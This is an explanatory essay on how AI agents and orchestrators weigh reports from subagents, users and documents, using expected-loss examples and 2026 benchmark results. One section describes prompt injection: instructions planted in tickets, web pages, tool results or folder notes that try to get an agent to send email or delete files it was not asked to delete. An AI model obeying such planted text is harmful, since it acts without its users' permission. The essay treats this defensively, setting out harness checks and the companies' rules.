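If p is the probability that acting is right, A is the loss from acting wrongly, and H is the loss from holding wrongly, then the expected loss is (1 − p)A from acting and pH from holding. If asking somebody else would settle the question, asking is the best choice whenever it loses less than either.

### The orchestrator and the server log

The subagent in the online shop reports that a wrong setting is stopping payments, while the orchestrator is 80% confident that the rewritten code is to blame. The orchestrator asks for the log entries. They show that at 02:10 somebody cut the time the server waits for the bank's reply from 30 seconds to 3, and that the first payment failed at 02:14. The orchestrator opens the settings file and finds the new value. It then asks what else happened in the hour before the first failure, and the subagent finds that the rewritten code went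 live at 02:05.

The timing therefore fits both explanations. Suppose the orchestrator becomes 75% confident that the setting is at fault. Restoring the old value would take effect at once and would waste only $200 worth of time if the setting was not the cause. Working on the code for another hour while the setting is wrong would lose $1,000 in sales. The delay from asking an engineer would cost $250.

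In an otherwise identical case, the old value takes effect only after a restart, and an unnecessary restart costs $4,000 in interrupted work. The table shows the expected loss from each choice.

| Choice | No restart needed | Restart needed |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the old value now | $50 | $1,000 |
| Work on the code for another hour | $750 | $750 |
| Ask an engineer first | $250 | $250 |

The orchestrator should restore the old value if no restart is needed and ask the engineer if one is. It is equally confident in both cases, so arguing further with the subagent about the cause would not help it choose. When the change is easy to undo, making it is also a good test. If payments resume, the setting was probably at fault. If they don't, the orchestrator can put the new value back and return to the code.

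### The reviewer and the odd line of code

A reviewer, either a senior engineer or a capable AI model, finds a line that makes a program wait two seconds when it starts. Nothing in the code explains the delay, so the reviewer wants to delete the line. A junior engineer objects that without the delay, the program can start before the database is ready and crash, which has caused an outage at the company before.

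The reviewer is probably better at reading code, but the junior's claim is about something that happened on a particular system, which reading the code can't reveal. The reviewer should ask for the incident report. If there isn't one, the junior's memory is the only evidence, and the reviewer has to consider the costs. Suppose an unexplained line wastes $50 worth of engineers' time a year, and an outage costs $20,000. Deleting the line is worthwhile only if the chance of that causing an outage within a year is below 0.25%. Even if such warnings were right only one time in ten, the reviewer should keep the line.

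The reviewer could delete the line on a test system and restart the program a few times, but this may prove little. If the program crashes on one start in a hundred without the line, ten restarts will all succeed about 90% of the time. It would take about 300 restarts to have a 95% chance of seeing a crash. Restoring the line would take only a minute but would not undo an outage.

The answer changes if the program no longer connects to a database when it starts. The junior is still right about the outage, but the program no longer needs the delay. The reviewer can confirm this from the current code, which it can judge better than the junior can, and then delete the line. It should still tell the junior why, since the junior may know of another program that relies on the delay.

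If the reviewer keeps the line, somebody should add a comment explaining why and linking to the incident report, so that the next reviewer has the information even if the junior has left. If the reviewer wants to delete the line without looking into the outage, the junior can follow the hospitals' two-challenge rule, which means objecting once more and then bringing in somebody else.

### The assistant and the local rule

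A user asks an AI assistant to plan a garden shed. The assistant remembers that her town requires sheds to stand at least one metre from the boundary. She replies that the council recently raised the minimum to two metres.

The assistant's memory of the old rule is hardly evidence against her, because it would still remember one metre if the council had changed the rule after its training cutoff. The assistant should consider how often such rules change and how often people are mistaken about a change. Suppose that 3% of such rules have changed since the cutoff, that half of the users affected would mention it, and that 1% of users whose rule has not changed would wrongly report a change. Out of 1,000 users, 15 would correctly report a change and about 10 would wrongly report one. The assistant should therefore be about 61% confident that she is right.

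The assistant can search the council's website, but it should check the date of any page it finds, because an old page would give the old distance whether or not the rule has changed. It can also ask where she read about the change. But it doesn't have to settle the question before it draws the plan. A shed two metres from the boundary complies with both the old rule and the new one, so the assistant should use her figure as long as the garden has room.

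Suppose instead that she says the council has reduced the distance to half a metre. The assistant should be as confident in her as before. But a shed half a metre from the boundary is legal only if she is right, and there is a 39% chance that she would have to move it. The assistant should ask for the notice or suggest that she call the council before anyone pours concrete. In the meantime, it can draw a plan that keeps to one metre.

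### Why believing a report differs from obeying it

The log gave the orchestrator a reason to change the setting, but the permission came from the shop's owner, who had asked it to restore payments.

Attackers exploit agents that confuse information with permission. In prompt injection, somebody plants text in a document, a web page or a tool result to redirect an agent that reads it. The agent often cannot ignore the source, because it needs the information for its task. *Keep untrusted content from authorizing agent actions* (2026), a guide by alokrm, gives the example of an assistant summarising a customer's support ticket. The assistant must read the ticket, but a sentence in the ticket cannot give it permission to send an email.

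The guide recommends that developers plan for cases where the model follows such a sentence anyway. Before the model reads the ticket, the surrounding software records who asked for the summary, which ticket it concerns and where the summary may go. The software then compares each action the model proposes with this record and blocks any email that the task does not allow. This check works even when the model fails to recognise the planted text.

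A subagent that accurately summarises a web page may also pass on instructions that an attacker planted there. The orchestrator should treat instructions in the subagent's report with the same suspicion as instructions on the page, even if the subagent has a good record of accuracy.

A warning in a document may justify stopping, even though the same document could not authorise an action. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete a folder, and the agent finds a note inside stating that the accounts department still needs the files. Whoever wrote the note has no authority over the agent, but the note is evidence that the user may have overlooked something. If asking the user costs $10 and deleting files that somebody needs costs $5,000, the agent should ask whenever the note has more than a 0.2% chance of being right.

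Now suppose the agent reads in the note that the neighboring folder is useless too and that it should delete both. Even if the agent were 99% sure that the second folder was useless, it should not delete it, because the user did not ask for that and the note cannot give permission. The agent needs no new permission, however, to ask a question before carrying out an order.

When a text tells an agent to stop, the agent should pause only what can safely wait, and then consult somebody through a channel that the source does not control. If the text gives a telephone number to call for confirmation, the agent should find the number elsewhere. The agent shouldn't stop everything, because an attacker could use false warnings to prevent useful work, and stopping is itself harmful if the agent is halfway through a backup or is checking payments for fraud.

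### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Both companies have published descriptions of how their models should behave, and both descriptions treat tool outputs as information. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) names three kinds of principals, the parties whose instructions Claude should act on: Anthropic, the businesses that build products with Claude, and users. If a document, search result or tool output contains instructions, Claude should take that into account but not treat them as orders. When Claude directs subagents, it has the role of a business or user towards them, and what they send back is also information.

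The constitution applies the same principle to approvals that pass through other agents. Suppose a subagent tells the orchestrator that the shop's owner has approved a restart. If the subagent has no authority to approve restarts, its message is only a report of approval, and the orchestrator should confirm it before doing anything harmful or irreversible. Anthropic also wants Claude to examine requests that would unlock new behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful. That rule concerns businesses and users, but the orchestrator should stop for the note in the folder for the same reason, which is that a mistaken request for caution usually does less harm.

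OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command, in which each instruction from OpenAI, a developer or a user has a level of authority that determines which one prevails in a conflict. In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, tool outputs have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", so the rule about tool outputs presumably still applies. The new version adds manipulation by third parties to its list of the main sources of risk. It also states that a model should not delegate to get around a restriction. An orchestrator that is not allowed to restart a server therefore should not have a subagent restart it.

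The revision also adds a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the change, notes that this includes context from tools. For example, an assistant could use a calendar entry to work out which meeting a user means, without treating the entry as an instruction about what to do.

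If the user with the shed decides to build half a metre from the boundary without calling the council, OpenAI's guidance favours leaving the choice to her. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should warn people who seem to be making a mistake but not replace their judgement with its own. The model may predict what she would want after more thought and raise that with her, but it should not treat that prediction as her decision.

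These rules are clearer about who may give an agent orders than about how far it should believe a report. They are also aims that models may not fully meet. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

### How well orchestrators use what comes back

Two benchmarks from 2026 give some idea of what orchestrators do with their subagents' results. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each. The orchestrator could not use tools or solve the task itself, and the researchers hid part of the material from it. It had to work through subagents running on small, cheap models such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. These subagents were therefore less capable than the stronger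 orchestrators but better informed.

One of the tasks closely resembles the case of the online shop. The orchestrator had to find the cause of a software failure from logs, performance measurements and records of how requests moved through the system. The best orchestrator, GPT-5.4, scored 10 out of 100, although it averaged about 50 across all eight tasks. The small models scored at most about 3 on this task when they worked alone, so they may never have found the decisive entries. GPT-5.4's low score therefore does not show that it misjudged the reports.

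Gao and colleagues also had a language model grade how well the orchestrators divided up the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. The grade for combining results gave credit for comparing the subagents' reports, using evidence to settle disagreements and changing course when a report contradicted the first guess. Orchestrators scored lowest overall on combining results, and weaker ones did especially badly. The grades agreed fairly well with a human's (a correlation of about 0.73). But a single grade covers both believing a wrong report and ignoring a right one, so we can't tell which was more common.

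In another experiment, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 notes from earlier runs, including a record of what each subagent model had done well or badly. Its score on finding the cause of failures rose from 10.0 to 16.4, but only to 12.6 when the notes left out the subagents' performance. Across four kinds of task, removing these records lowered scores more than removing either of the other two kinds of notes.

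This is the closest thing to experimental support for comparing a source's record with one's own confidence, but it is indirect. The orchestrator could also use the records to choose a model for each job, and better choices alone might explain the gain. With 50 examples, the difference between 16.4 and 12.6 is about two solved failures. The notes also came from runs on the same benchmark, so they might help less with new work.

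*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do better with subagents than without them. Eight models each did 166 office tasks, both alone and with the option of delegating parts of the work. One such task was to gather data from several systems and turn them into a spreadsheet and a presentation. The researchers then classified the reasons for any difference.

With subagents, GPT-5.6-Sol failed 45 tasks that it had solved alone, and solved only 9 that it had failed alone. The researchers attributed 33 of the 45 failures to errors or unchecked results that passed from a subagent into the rest of the work. The same cause accounted for 14 of the 22 tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved alone but failed with subagents.

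In one of its failures, GPT-5.6-Sol was asked to analyse the workload of teaching assistants. A subagent examined the data in only a few steps and returned a short summary that left out information the task required. The agents that wrote the spreadsheet and the emails relied on the summary without checking it. Together the agents took 41 steps and failed, while the same model working alone had succeeded in 21. Asking the subagent for the observations behind its summary, or for what it had left out, might have revealed the gap.

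Other models did better with subagents. With them, Qwen-3.8-Max solved 20 tasks that it had failed alone and failed only 3 that it had solved alone. In 7 of the 20, subagents had checked the work and fixed mistakes, which supports checking results before using them.

MS-Eval provides little evidence about deference to weaker sources, because the subagents apparently ran on the same model as the main agent and differed only in their instructions, tools and material. Some of the changes in outcome also occurred without subagents. When Claude Sonnet 5 could delegate but didn't, it solved 7 tasks it had failed when working alone and failed 7 it had solved, which must be due to chance or the change in its instructions.

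Neither benchmark counts how often an orchestrator rejects a correct report. Ding and colleagues have a category for bad results that spread, but none for good results that the main agent rejected. A developer who used only these figures would have reason to make orchestrators rely less on their subagents, but could not tell whether this was causing them to ignore the one agent that had read the log.
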